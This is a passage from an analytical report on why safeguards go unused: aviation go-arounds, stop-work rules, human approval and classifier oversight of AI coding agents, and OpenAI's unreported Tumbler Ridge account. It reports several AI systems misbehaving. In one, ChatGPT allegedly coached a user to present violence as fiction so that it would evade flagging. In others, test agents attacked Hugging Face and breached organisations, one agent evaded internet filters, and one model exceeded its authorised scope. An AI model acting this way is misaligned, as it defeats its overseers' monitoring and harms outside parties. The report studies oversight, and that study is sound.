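The findings on the judges and the Swedish caseworkers support Green's view that officials often override algorithms poorly, but they do not show that the tools were flawed. In both places, decisions would have been more accurate on average if officials had followed the algorithm more closely. This supports reducing officials' discretion as much as it supports using fewer algorithms.

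Allegheny County is the best evidence against the stronger claim that people cannot correct a tool's errors, since workers there investigated many children whose scores were far too low. The Colorado experiment also showed that caseworkers can protect children better with a score than without one. In both places, staff had information about the case that the tool lacked, and the authority to act on it. A Polish clerk with only a few minutes to decide and a nervous supervisor had the same formal power to disagree, but was much less likely to use it well.

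Even in Allegheny County, the evidence that workers corrected wrong scores came too late to inform the decision to adopt the tool. Researchers could gather it only because the software failed while the county was using it and the county was open about the failure. Under Green's proposal, an agency would need such evidence before it started using a tool.

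## Stopping work in progress: aircraft approaches, production lines and AI agents

An official deciding whether to override an algorithm usually has the file and some time to think. Other safeguards require someone to interrupt an activity that will otherwise run to its end. For example, an airliner 500 feet above the runway and descending at a normal 700 feet a minute will reach it in about 43 seconds.

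### When pilots should abandon a landing

In a go-around, pilots break off a landing, add power and climb away, usually to try again. Airlines require one when an approach is "unstable". IATA's *Examining Unstable Approaches Risk Mitigating Efforts*, from the airlines' trade association, explains that the criteria rest on a series of "gates", points by which the plane must meet set limits. The Flight Safety Foundation, an aviation safety organisation, published an influential set of criteria in 2000. An approach is stable if:

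- the plane is on the correct path and needs only small corrections
- its speed is no more than 20 knots above the reference landing speed, and not below it
- it is descending at no more than 1,000 feet a minute
- the wheels, flaps and engine power are set for landing
- the crew have finished their briefings and checklists.

The plane must meet all of these by 1,000 feet when the pilots are relying on instruments, or by 500 feet in clear conditions. If it fails any of them below that height, the crew must go around at once.

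Airlines can count eligible cases far more easily than hospitals or police forces can, because aircraft record most of the data automatically. *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (Blajev and Curtis, 2017), the final report of a Flight Safety Foundation study, puts the share of unstable approaches at 3.5 to 4 per cent. Crews continued to land in 95 to 97 per cent of these cases, so they used the safeguard, a go-around, in 3 to 5 per cent. The most commonly quoted figure is 3 per cent. The Foundation also cites studies by Airbus and the US Federal Aviation Administration that found 2 to 3 per cent.

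A separate dataset supports a rate this low. Blajev and Curtis found that crews went around on 0.29 per cent of approaches in records of almost 500,000 flights. Even if every go-around had followed an unstable approach, crews would have abandoned only 7 or 8 per cent of unstable approaches, unless such approaches were unusually rare at these airlines. The true share must be lower, because crews also go around for other reasons, such as a plane on the runway.

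The use rate under airlines' written policies may be even lower. Most policies require a go-around when a plane exceeds one limit, but many airlines' monitoring programmes report an approach only when it exceeds more than one. These programmes leave out the mildest cases, in which crews are probably least likely to go around. A couple of airlines told the project that their crews complied almost every time. Nobody verified this, but if it is true, crews can follow the rule.

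Managers often did not know how rarely crews complied. Only 34 of the 128 managers in the study estimated how often crews complied across the industry, and their estimates averaged 20 per cent. Estimates for managers' own airlines averaged 34 per cent. Managers who cared about the subject were probably more likely to answer, so the rest may have known even less.

### How many accidents go-arounds could prevent

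According to the summary of the project's report, go-arounds could prevent 54 per cent of all accidents. This figure combines the finding that 65 per cent of accidents happen during approach and landing with the finding that a go-around could have prevented 83 per cent of runway excursions, in which a plane runs off the runway. But excursions made up only 33 per cent of accidents, so the second finding supports a figure of about 27 per cent. Blajev and Curtis also cite an analysis that judged more than 80 per cent of all approach and landing accidents preventable, which would support the 54 per cent figure. Analysts made these judgements about preventability in hindsight.

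Perfect compliance at the gates would prevent fewer accidents than either figure suggests. Fifty-two per cent of landing excursions followed a stable approach and went wrong only during the landing. IATA lists an unstable approach as a contributing factor in 26 per cent of approach and landing accidents between 2016 and 2020.

Continuing an unstable approach is still much riskier than continuing a stable one. If the 4 per cent of approaches that are unstable account for 48 per cent of landing excursions, an unstable approach is about 22 times as likely to end in one. Bad weather probably explains part of that gap, since it can destabilise an approach and also make the runway slippery. But excursions are so rare that almost every pilot who continues an unstable approach will land safely. These pilots may conclude that the criteria for a stable approach are useless, as a nurse might about emergency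 calls after seeing patients recover without them.

### How pilots who continued differed

The project surveyed 2,340 pilots about an unstable approach they had flown. In the previous five years, about half had gone around on one unstable approach and continued to land on another. The survey randomly assigned these pilots to describe one of the two, so the comparison below is not between cautious pilots and reckless ones. Scores run from 1 to 6.

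| Average score | Described a go-around | Described continuing |
|---|---|---|
| Judged the instability risky or unmanageable | 4.20 | 2.36 |
| Had a gut feeling of threat | 4.30 | 3.29 |
| Could anticipate a go-around | 4.11 | 3.29 |
| Felt confident of flying a go-around well | 5.29 | 5.34 |
| Expected the company to support a go-around | 5.06 | 4.95 |
| Felt tired | 2.75 | 2.92 |

Only the differences in the first three rows are statistically significant. Pilots who continued were about as confident and as tired as those who went around, but they thought they were in much less danger. Only 13 per cent of them recalled a crew member prompting a go-around, compared with 56 per cent in the go-around groups.

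Blajev and Curtis conclude that the pilots who continued were less aware of their situation, but those pilots may have been in less danger. The random assignment determined only which event a pilot described, and conditions differed between the two kinds of event. Pilots lacked adequate visual references in 19 per cent of the go-arounds and 10 per cent of the continued approaches, and the runway was contaminated, for example by water or ice, in 12 and 6 per cent respectively. Pilots also knew how the approach had ended, and a safe landing may have led them to remember it as less dangerous.

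Many of the pilots who continued their approaches regretted it, though, so good judgement cannot explain all of those decisions. When asked whether they should have decided differently, pilots who continued averaged 4.15 out of 6, while those who went around averaged 1.43.

Fear of being reprimanded by the company does not explain much either. Only 4 to 7 per cent of pilots in these two groups said their company reprimanded pilots for going around, and about half said it did not reprimand pilots for continuing an unstable approach.

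### Criteria that pilots did not believe

Another explanation is that the criteria were too strict for pilots to take seriously. Asked in the survey when they would personally go around, pilots generally thought the plane should be on the right path by about 800 feet, and that they could correct its speed and rate of descent until about 500. The criteria also seemed inconsistent. They required a go-around for a small deviation at 900 feet on a straight approach, but let a plane keep turning until 300 feet on a circling approach, in which the pilot manoeuvres visually to line up with a runway.

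However, pilots who described continuing the approach agreed with their company's policies almost as much as those who described going around, with average scores of 4.24 and 4.29 out of 6. A pilot may think a rule is sensible in general but too strict for a long, dry runway on a calm day.

Blajev and Curtis proposed new criteria, which they wanted airlines to test before the Foundation adopted them.

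| Height | Criteria from 2000 | Proposal from 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 feet | Go around if unstable in instrument conditions | Have wheels and flaps set, or continue only if the plane can be stable by 500 feet |
| 500 feet | Go around if unstable in clear conditions | Be fully stable, or continue only if the crew can correct the problem by 300 feet |
| 300 feet | No separate gate | Go around at once if unstable |

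The proposal is more lenient about height but stricter about speed, allowing 10 knots above the reference speed instead of 20. To check that 300 feet left enough room, Blajev and Curtis considered a plane with idle engines descending at 1,500 feet a minute, twice the normal rate. If the engines took eight seconds to respond, the plane would lose about 200 feet, leaving 100. In later simulator experiments, pilots touched down about as well when they made the decision at 300 feet as at 500, but their landings differed significantly when they decided at 100.

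The proposal would also have the pilot who is not flying announce at each gate, on every approach, whether the plane is stable. Many existing calls are required only when something is wrong, so silence could mean that all is well, that the pilot hasn't noticed a problem, or that she doesn't want to challenge the captain.

A lower gate would raise the use rate even if no pilot behaved differently. Suppose crews abandon 30 of 1,000 unstable approaches, and 600 of the others become stable by 300 feet. Only 400 approaches would count as unstable under the new criteria, so the use rate would rise from 3 to 7.5 per cent. An airline would need to look at its landings as well as its compliance rate to know whether the change had made flying safer.

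### The risks of going around

Part of the argument for a lower gate is that go-arounds are themselves dangerous. Pilots can lose control of the plane, stray off the required track or come too close to other traffic. One in ten go-around reports describes a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding the aircraft's performance limits. Go-around accidents are rarer than landing accidents but kill more people per accident. Pilots also get little practice. A short-haul pilot may go around once or twice a year, and a long-haul pilot once every two or three years.

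If crews abandoned every approach that was unstable under the old criteria, go-arounds would rise from about 3 to about 42 per 1,000 approaches. AIN's *FSF Study Recommends New Go-around SOPs* (2016) gives an estimate of 330 airline go-arounds a day with full compliance. This looks far too low for the whole industry, because at 42 per 1,000 approaches it would cover only about 8,000 flights a day.

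An unnecessary go-around exposes everyone on board to a small physical risk, unlike most unnecessary calls to a hospital emergency team, so the safest use rate under the 2000 criteria may have been below 100 per cent. This does not show that a 3 per cent rate was safe because, as Blajev and Curtis point out, the approaches that crews continue include the most dangerous ones.

### The line-stop cord and stop-work authority

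Toyota made stopping much easier on its assembly lines. A worker who notices a problem pulls a cord, and a team leader comes to help. The line keeps moving while they work on the problem, and stops only if they haven't fixed it by the time the car reaches the end of that workstation. The worker therefore only has to decide whether to ask for help, not whether a loose bolt justifies stopping the line. Toyota expects workers to ask for help often.

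Many construction and energy companies instead give every worker "stop-work authority", the written right to halt a job that looks unsafe. Someone who uses it may bring colleagues and contractors to a standstill immediately, without a team leader visiting first. If a supervisor then fixes the hazard and thanks the person who raised it, others will learn that they can stop work too, but if he asks who will pay for the delay, workers may never use the right again.

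The proposed calls on the flight deck work similarly to the cord. A pilot who says "not configured" at 1,000 feet gives her colleague a chance to correct the problem before they have to abandon the landing. Blajev and Curtis also recommend that airlines set targets for compliance and follow up every unstable landing without punishing the crew. Many airlines' monitoring programmes don't report approaches that exceed only one limit, so pilots may conclude that managers don't take the rule seriously either.

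### Approving what an AI agent does

People who work with AI agents can stop them by refusing permission for an action or by interrupting the agent while it is working. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, originally asked users by default to approve each command or file change.

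A permission prompt works in the opposite way to a go-around, because the action waits until the user answers. An inattentive user who does nothing is therefore safe. The safeguard fails when she approves a harmful action without reading it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the cause "approval fatigue", a form of alarm fatigue.

Users approved about 93 per cent of prompts, according to Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, a commentary for security professionals. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the share at 97 per cent. Like a low override rate, a high approval rate does not prove that people aren't paying attention, because most requests are probably harmless.

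The use rate is the share of *dangerous* requests that people refuse. Anthropic has tested that too, and the software vendor Hyrax reports the results.

| Who reviewed the dangerous commands | Share blocked |
|---|---|
| Human testers, overall | 13.6% (143 of 1,053) |
| Human testers, early in a session | about 17% |
| Human testers, after 50 or more prompts | about 5% |
| An automated check | 89% (937 of 1,053) |

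This is much stronger evidence of a problem than the approval rate. The decline during a session looks like fatigue, although testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who read least carefully from the start. Fatigue cannot fully explain the misses, since testers missed more than four in five dangerous commands even early on. Some may not have understood what a command would do. Testers may also have been less careful than programmers whose own work was at risk.

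Hyrax adds that users rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code showed them before starting work, and infers that they read plans carefully but click through prompts by reflex. That may be right, though a user can also reject a safe plan because she wants something else, and a plan gives her more to disagree with than a single command does.

### Approving less and interrupting more

Experienced users of Claude Code rely less on approval prompts but interrupt the agent more often. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of them. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted 5 per cent of turns, and more experienced users about 9 per cent. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

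Anthropic's preferred explanation is that users move from approving each step to watching the work and intervening when something goes wrong. A user who approves every action has little need to interrupt, because she can refuse the ones she dislikes. Once she stops approving them individually, interrupting becomes her main way to intervene. Another possible explanation is that people stop paying attention once they trust the agent.

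The increase in interruptions suggests that users are not completely inattentive, but it is weak evidence that they monitor carefully. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. Their turns may also be longer. If each turn lasted twice as long, interrupting 9 per cent of turns instead of 5 would mean slightly fewer interruptions per minute. The averages also don't show whether the users who approve everything automatically are the ones who interrupt.

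There is little direct evidence that people interrupted the agent to guard against harm. Anthropic used its own AI to classify a sample of 500,000 interruptions. In 32 per cent, users supplied missing technical information or corrections. In 17 per cent, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 14 per cent, users had enough help to continue alone or wanted to take the next step themselves. Some corrections may have prevented serious damage, but the categories do not separate those from routine guidance.

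One programmer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* usually has three or four sessions going at once and checks in when he needs to. He goes back to reviewing each action when the work affects other teams. This fits Anthropic's interpretation, because he gives the most attention to work that could cause trouble for others. But he cannot watch four sessions at the same time, and he may not know when he needs to check in.

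To separate the two readings, researchers would need to know which actions users ought to have stopped. They could randomly assign programmers either to approve each step or to watch the agent work, include harmful but contained actions in both groups, and record how many each group stopped and how quickly. Speed matters because interrupting an agent after it has deleted a file may be too late. They could repeat the test with new and experienced users. The 13.6 per cent figure measures only how well people approve individual commands, and Anthropic's published interruption rates do not measure how well people who watch an agent stop harmful actions.

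Even so, Anthropic recommends against rules requiring people to approve every action, arguing that they would add friction without necessarily improving safety. Its test results support the criticism of approval prompts but do not establish that watching agents works better, especially outside programming, where checking an agent's work may take as much expertise as doing it. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in letting its agents work with fewer interruptions.

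### Automated checks in place of prompts

In March 2026 Anthropic introduced "auto mode", in which an automated classifier sorts actions into safe and risky and takes over most of the approvals. Auto mode became the default for individual and small-team subscribers in August, while large organisations still had to choose it. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the user eventually gets a prompt if the classifier keeps blocking the agent's actions.

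BestHub's *What Problem Does Claude Code’s Auto Mode Actually Solve?* reports earlier error rates for the classifier, which wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 real requests from inside the company. It missed 5.7 per cent of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, and 17 per cent of 52 actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With only 52 cases, the true rate could plausibly be between about 9 and 30 per cent. In the later comparison with human testers, the classifier missed 11 per cent.

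A classifier with a false-alarm rate of 0.4 per cent can still block more harmless actions than dangerous ones, because most actions are harmless. Suppose 10 of 10,000 actions are dangerous. If the classifier caught 89 per cent of them, it would stop about 9 and wrongly block about 40 others. About four in five blocks would be false alarms, and a person who had to review them all might soon start approving blocked actions by habit too.

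Cursor, which makes a rival programming tool, avoids much of this by sending the explanation for a block back to the agent, which can often find a safer way. Cursor says that its classifier blocks about 4 per cent of the actions it reviews, but that users are interrupted in only about 7 per cent of chats. The 4 per cent cannot be compared with Anthropic's 0.4 per cent, because it includes justified blocks and leaves out the many routine actions that Cursor never sends to the classifier.

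All these error rates come from companies that sell the tools, and they measure the classifier more fully than the user, who remains responsible. A user who sees one prompt a day may read it more carefully than one who sees fifty, but may also show automation bias by assuming that anything the classifier let through is safe. Anthropic still advised users to run auto mode in isolated environments when it launched the feature, because a dangerous action that both the classifier and the user miss can do less damage there.

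## Passing warnings up inside AI companies

A programmer who dislikes what an AI agent is doing can stop it herself. An AI company may see signs that a customer is planning violence, but the police will find out only if someone at the company decides to tell them.

### From an automated flag to a call to the police

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how a worrying conversation moves through the company that makes ChatGPT:

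1. Automated systems analyse what users write and do, and flag possible violations of the company's rules.
2. Trained reviewers read the flagged material in context. They can dismiss it, act against the account or escalate the case.
3. A small number of cases get a deeper investigation, which assesses the risk using structured criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult ones.
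4. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

Only the first step is fully automatic. Breaking the rules is enough for a ban, but a referral requires a credible and imminent danger. OpenAI can therefore ban someone it considers dangerous without reporting them.

### The Tumbler Ridge account

In June 2025, OpenAI managers decided not to contact Canadian police about Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager from Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. Over several days she had described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT, and automated systems flagged her account. About a dozen employees discussed the posts, and some urged senior managers to contact the police, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which summarises Wall Street Journal reporting. OpenAI banned the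 account. It told reporters that it had found no credible or imminent planning, according to The Independent's *OpenAI employees raised alarm about mass shooting suspect months ago*.

Van Rootselaar then opened a second account. On 10 February 2026 she killed her mother and half-brother at home and six people at the local secondary school, five of them students, before killing herself.

| Step | What happened to the June 2025 warning | What remains disputed or unknown |
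|---|---|---|
| Automated detection | Systems flagged the first account | Whether they ever flagged the second |
| Human review | About a dozen employees discussed it, and some wanted to tell the police | How serious the investigators judged the risk to be |
| Senior decision | Leaders found that the case did not meet the threshold | Who decided, and for what reasons |
| Outside notification | OpenAI banned the account and told nobody outside | Whether the police could have prevented the attack |

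OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) after the shooting. Global News' *Federal government raises concerns over OpenAI safety measures after B.C. tragedy* (2026) gives the province's version of events. On 11 February, in a meeting arranged weeks earlier, company officials and a provincial representative discussed a possible Canadian office. OpenAI may not have found the account by then. The next day the company asked for an RCMP contact. The province said OpenAI did not tell anyone in government that it might have evidence about the shootings. The Wall Street Journal made the June decision public on 20 February.

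### Whether the decision was a miss

This case may not count as a failure to use the safeguard, because it may not have met the criteria in force at the time. NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports that victims' families allege OpenAI's investigators found "a credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended telling the police. Even if that is true, the criteria also required the threat to be imminent, and the attack came eight months later. OpenAI's leaders could have applied the written criteria correctly and still left a dangerous person unreported, in which case the fault was in the criteria.

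The leaders may instead have read the criteria too narrowly. According to Narcity's *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, the magazine Mother Jones reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had banned the account over talk of attacking a famous shopping mall. A named target makes a threat more credible but does not show when an attack might happen.

On 26 February, OpenAI's vice-president for global policy, Ann O'Leary, wrote to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, that the company would refer the account to police if it discovered the account today. OpenAI's revised referral criteria allow for users who never mention a target, a weapon or a date, according to BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure*.

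AFP's *OpenAI says it would now alert police over potential threats* (2026) quotes the letter as dating various policy changes to "several months ago", so some of the new criteria may have been in force before the shooting, while Van Rootselaar's file remained closed. A ban ends the company's business with a user, so nobody has an obvious reason to reopen the file when the criteria change. By September, OpenAI had reviewed past cases, according to Solomon's office.

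The second account points to a separate failure, in detection, because OpenAI says it did not know about the account until after the attack. Mark Follman, who wrote the Mother Jones article, reported that on the second account ChatGPT explained why the first had attracted attention, and advised presenting violence as fiction so that it would "never get flagged again". In *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026), Follman says the company has not told him whether its systems flagged the account. *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026) describes a further media report, in November, alleging that ChatGPT had advised the shooter on assembling and using 3D-printed weapons accessories. If no person at OpenAI saw these conversations, better decisions by its managers could not have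 helped at that stage.

It is also unclear whether a referral would have worked. According to *OpenAI outlines steps to boost safety measures* (Jones and Acharya, 2026), police already knew that Van Rootselaar had a history of mental health problems, and had removed guns from her home and later returned them. If officers still had the guns, they might have decided to keep them after reading her conversations with ChatGPT. Or they might have just filed the conversations with the earlier warnings, as happened with the warnings about Robert Card in Maine.

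### Why OpenAI held back

OpenAI gave two main reasons for its high threshold for referring users to police, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT activity flagged internally 7 months before tragedy* (2026). It cited users' privacy, and it argued that police turning up unannounced after a mistaken referral can distress a young person and their family.

Staff from investigations, operations, product policy and legal had already met in the summer of 2025 to review about ten cases and settle the criteria for referrals. Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, which also relays the Wall Street Journal's reporting, describes the meeting. OpenAI was then referring roughly 15 to 30 cases a year. The investigators wanted to refer far more, while the legal team argued for more privacy, a view that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had reportedly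 expressed internally.

Two of the cases involved teenagers and possible school shootings. OpenAI told police about a student in Tennessee who seemed to be using ChatGPT to plan one. It did not report a boy in Texas who spent hours at a time role-playing shooting his classmates and had uploaded a map of his school and pictures of himself with a gun. Employees know of no violence by him since.

From what is publicly known about the two files, a reviewer in 2025 could easily have thought the Texas boy more dangerous than Van Rootselaar. The boy's case shows how hard these predictions are, but it doesn't prove that silence was right. A boy with access to a gun and a plan of his school might have needed help even if he was never going to use either.

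Two outside experts quoted in BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy* share the company's concern about privacy. Michael Geist, a law professor, said people would be reluctant to have Google monitor their emails and report on them, and that he saw little difference with a chatbot. Mike Zajko, a sociologist, said compulsory reporting would increase existing worries about how much sensitive information these companies hold. Their objection is stronger against a new legal duty than against the referral that OpenAI's staff proposed in June 2025. Employees had already read those conversations, so a referral would have disclosed them to one more party. A duty backed by penalties would probably lead companies to scan and read much more.

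### How many accounts looked like this one

The file stands out in hindsight because of the shooting, but the reviewers in June 2025 saw it among others. OpenAI has not published how many of those files contained similar material or what became of those users.

That number affects whether a lower threshold makes sense. Suppose that one in 1,000 people with such an account would go on to attack someone, and that a police visit would prevent one attack in ten. OpenAI would have to refer 10,000 people to prevent one attack, and 9,990 of those people would never have attacked anyone. By the threshold model of hospital calls, this is worthwhile only if an attack is about 10,000 times as harmful as an unnecessary visit. If one in 50 would attack, 500 referrals would be enough. Many people would accept 500 referrals to prevent one attack but hesitate at 10,000. OpenAI could begin to estimate the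 rate by asking police what happened to a sample of the people it had banned.

The company did publish a count in October 2026, reporting more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*). At that pace it would make at least 800 a year, about 27 to 53 times the earlier figure of 15 to 30.

However, the two figures come from different sources and may not count the same things. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) notes that OpenAI gave no breakdown by outcome or country, no figure for an earlier quarter and no way to check the total. Looser criteria, better detection and more users could have contributed to the rise. Defensive reporting could have contributed too, since dozens of people were by then suing the company over a referral it had not made.

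Other published counts are easier to find but measure different things. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US clearing house for child abuse reports, between January and June 2026. US law requires companies to report apparent child sexual abuse material once they know about it, and an image is usually easier to judge than a person's intentions. The same page lists 28 emergency government requests for user data, which don't show how often OpenAI volunteers a warning.

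Better detection could ease the trade-off between missing threats and troubling harmless people. In early tests, OpenAI's new tool for finding abusive images flagged 48 per cent fewer images than before while catching the same number of abusive ones, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (2026). Nobody has published a similar result for threats of violence.

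### What OpenAI changed

In the February letter, OpenAI promised a direct point of contact with Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks of the thresholds in its automated systems. Solomon replied that he had not seen a detailed plan for carrying out these promises. His office said in September that it was still too early to call the changes sufficient and the Canadian AI Safety Institute was reviewing OpenAI's practices.

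From July, parents with linked accounts could learn that OpenAI had closed their teenager's account over violence. In October the company announced that ChatGPT would be able to end a conversation by itself when someone seemed fixated on violence, and that several such endings might lead to a paused account. These measures require less judgement from staff than a police referral, but they are weaker. Van Rootselaar got round even a complete ban by opening another account.

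An alert also has to arrive in time. In October, the non-profit Common Sense Media found that ChatGPT's version for teenagers often alerted parents late or not at all to conversations about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, according to CNA's *OpenAI to limit weapons information for teens on ChatGPT in violence-prevention push*. Those alerts concern a different danger but depend on similar detection and review.

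OpenAI's first Community Safety Report is due in early 2027 and will cover the second half of 2026. Its most useful figure would be the number of cases that reached a full investigation and went no further, especially if someone outside the company had checked a sample of them.

### The lawsuits of 2026

Seven families sued OpenAI and Altman in a federal court in California in April. Another 30 people who had been at the school, including students, teachers and a principal, filed suits on 2 September. They added the allegation that the global affairs team, which handles public relations and is led by the political strategist Chris Lehane, had overruled the safety staff.

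OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told NPR it was "absolutely false" that Lehane took part in the original decision or that the investigators reported to him. He also said that political and public relations considerations played no role. On the day of the new filings, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the first seven cases, arguing that British Columbia was the better place to hear them.

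No court has yet tested the families' account or Kwon's. If the families are right, the people who decided had a conflict of interest, much as doctors in the immigration removal centres did, and removing the public relations team from decisions would fix that. It would not fix the problem if Kwon is right that OpenAI's staff disagreed in good faith about how much evidence should outweigh a user's privacy.

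British Columbia and the local school board brought their own suit on 21 September. The province wants to recover public spending on policing, health care and a replacement school. In *B.C. sues OpenAI*, Sharma (2026) counts the suit as the 38th Tumbler Ridge case in that court. Sharma researched the briefing with the help of an AI model made by Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI.

Its first claim relies on *Tarasoff*, a 1976 case in which the California Supreme Court held that a psychotherapist whose patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. Sharma notes that no court has applied such a duty to an AI company. A therapist knows the patient, while OpenAI's reviewers had only a user's writing. The patient in *Tarasoff* also had an identifiable victim in mind, and nothing made public shows that this user named anyone at the school.

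Another claim is that OpenAI publicly undertook to detect and refer threats, then did so carelessly. If a court accepted only this claim, a company that promised nothing would be safer from lawsuits than one that ran a flawed system. That could discourage companies from looking for threats at all. A general duty to warn would avoid that problem but would lead to more referrals made to avoid liability.

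In October the attorneys general of eight US states also sued OpenAI. They allege that ChatGPT coached users to harm themselves or others and helped people plan violence.

### The Medicare portal

A different kind of incident in 2026 involved access to the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The access happened in June and OpenAI was aware of it in August, but the Australian government did not learn of it until 10 September.

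At least a month therefore passed before OpenAI knew, and another 10 to 40 days before the government did. The warning was late at both stages but did get through, whereas at Tumbler Ridge the automated systems worked quickly and senior staff stopped the warning.

Some delay may be reasonable while investigators find out what happened. But only the people who run a portal can fully check its records and close a gap in it, so an early, incomplete warning may be more useful to them than a thorough one weeks later. Telling a government about access to its own system also raises fewer privacy problems than reporting a customer's conversations to the police.

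### When companies stopped their own work

AI companies interrupted their own work several times in 2026, even though this set them back. In July, during a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI concluded that its agents had probably carried it out. OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

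| Announced or reported in 2026 | What stopped | What came before | Apparent trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI's internal work on its Astra model that lacked stronger controls | The company could not rule out that Astra had reached its "Critical" level | A written threshold |
| 18 August | Part of OpenAI's training, for two weeks | The attack on Hugging Face | An incident |
| 31 August | Anthropic's external hacking evaluations and some higher-risk training | Its models had breached three real organisations during tests | An incident |
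| 25 September | OpenAI's other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | An agent had evaded internet restrictions during training | An incident |
| 28 September | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in tests | Discretion, as far as anyone outside knows |

The first row comes closest to a safeguard that works from written criteria. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets thresholds for dangerous capability in advance, and Reuters described the pause in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). Crossing the threshold set conditions for Astra's release but did not prevent it. OpenAI confirmed on 1 September that the model had crossed the threshold, and two days later it began a limited release, reserving the model's most powerful hacking abilities for a small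 group of testers.

Incidents preceded three of the other pauses. Anthropic described its pause in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a month after disclosing that its models had broken into the three organisations during badly configured tests, some as early as April. The Press Trust of India linked OpenAI's September pause to an agent that got past its internet filter on 20 September, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. On either account, OpenAI acted after an agent had gone somewhere it should not have been, too late to prevent the incident.

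The shelved release is more encouraging, because the company acted on test results before the public could use the model. Reuters reported the story in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal. It isn't publicly known whether a written rule required the decision or executives thought the risk was too great.

These five cases show that companies can pause work. They don't show how often companies do so, because nobody outside knows how often work continued after a worrying test result. Commercial pressure could explain why most of the pauses were short or partial, although a limited pause may be the right response when the fault is narrow.

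### A pause that depends on competitors

Anthropic used to have a broader written trigger, a pledge in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if its safeguards were not adequate for what its models could do. A new version of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

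Inadequate safeguards alone used to be enough for a case to qualify for a pause. Now Anthropic must also be well ahead of its competitors, and Anthropic itself judges whether it is. The argument for the change is that a developer that stops alone may hand the lead to a less careful one, leaving the world no safer. But the new condition is hardest to meet in a close race, when companies have the strongest reasons to cut corners. If two developers are level and each will pause only when it is ahead, neither will pause, even if both would prefer to stop together.

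Anthropic suspended evaluations six months later, which shows that it could still interrupt work without a broad pledge. But putting off some tests for a few weeks sets a company back far less than halting model development while rivals continue.

### What staff can do when managers say no

The employees who wanted to report Van Rootselaar raised the case with senior managers, who disagreed. Another internal channel to the same managers would have changed little, so the protections that matter most are those for people who take warnings above their managers or outside the company.

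California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, regulates developers of the most advanced AI models. It forbids them to retaliate against staff responsible for managing critical safety risks who report certain dangers to the authorities or to someone inside the company with power to investigate. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and pass reports to their officers and directors at least quarterly.

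The protection covers breaches of the law itself and "catastrophic" risks, which the law defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than a billion dollars of damage in a single incident. It probably wouldn't cover an investigator worried about one violent customer, though other California laws protect employees who report illegal conduct. SB 53 also gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Its definition of an incident is narrow, and access to a government portal would often not count if nobody was injured. OpenAI has called for updates to the law, according to its *Pacing our model development*.

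There is little public evidence of how often staff use these channels. The state's first annual summary of reports from protected employees is not due until 2027. In most known examples, people used other routes. The families in Tumbler Ridge learned of the June 2025 warning because people familiar with OpenAI's discussions described them to the Wall Street Journal. David Robinson, who says he led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports on new models, resigned and argued in The Atlantic that OpenAI's culture was broken. The company responded that it continues to improve its safety measures.

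## Changing who or what activates the safeguard

Training, reminders and feedback all leave the same staff member to decide whether to activate a safeguard. An institution can instead let the person at risk activate it, allow more people to call for it, apply it by default, or screen everyone. These changes can greatly increase use, but they do not always measurably improve outcomes for the people they reach.

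### Prisoners who ask a court themselves

US federal courts can shorten a prisoner's sentence for "extraordinary and compelling reasons", such as a terminal illness. This is called compassionate release, although some prisoners whose sentences are shortened do not leave prison at once. Until December 2018, a judge could consider a reduction only if the director of the Federal Bureau of Prisons requested it, and prisoners could not ask the court themselves.

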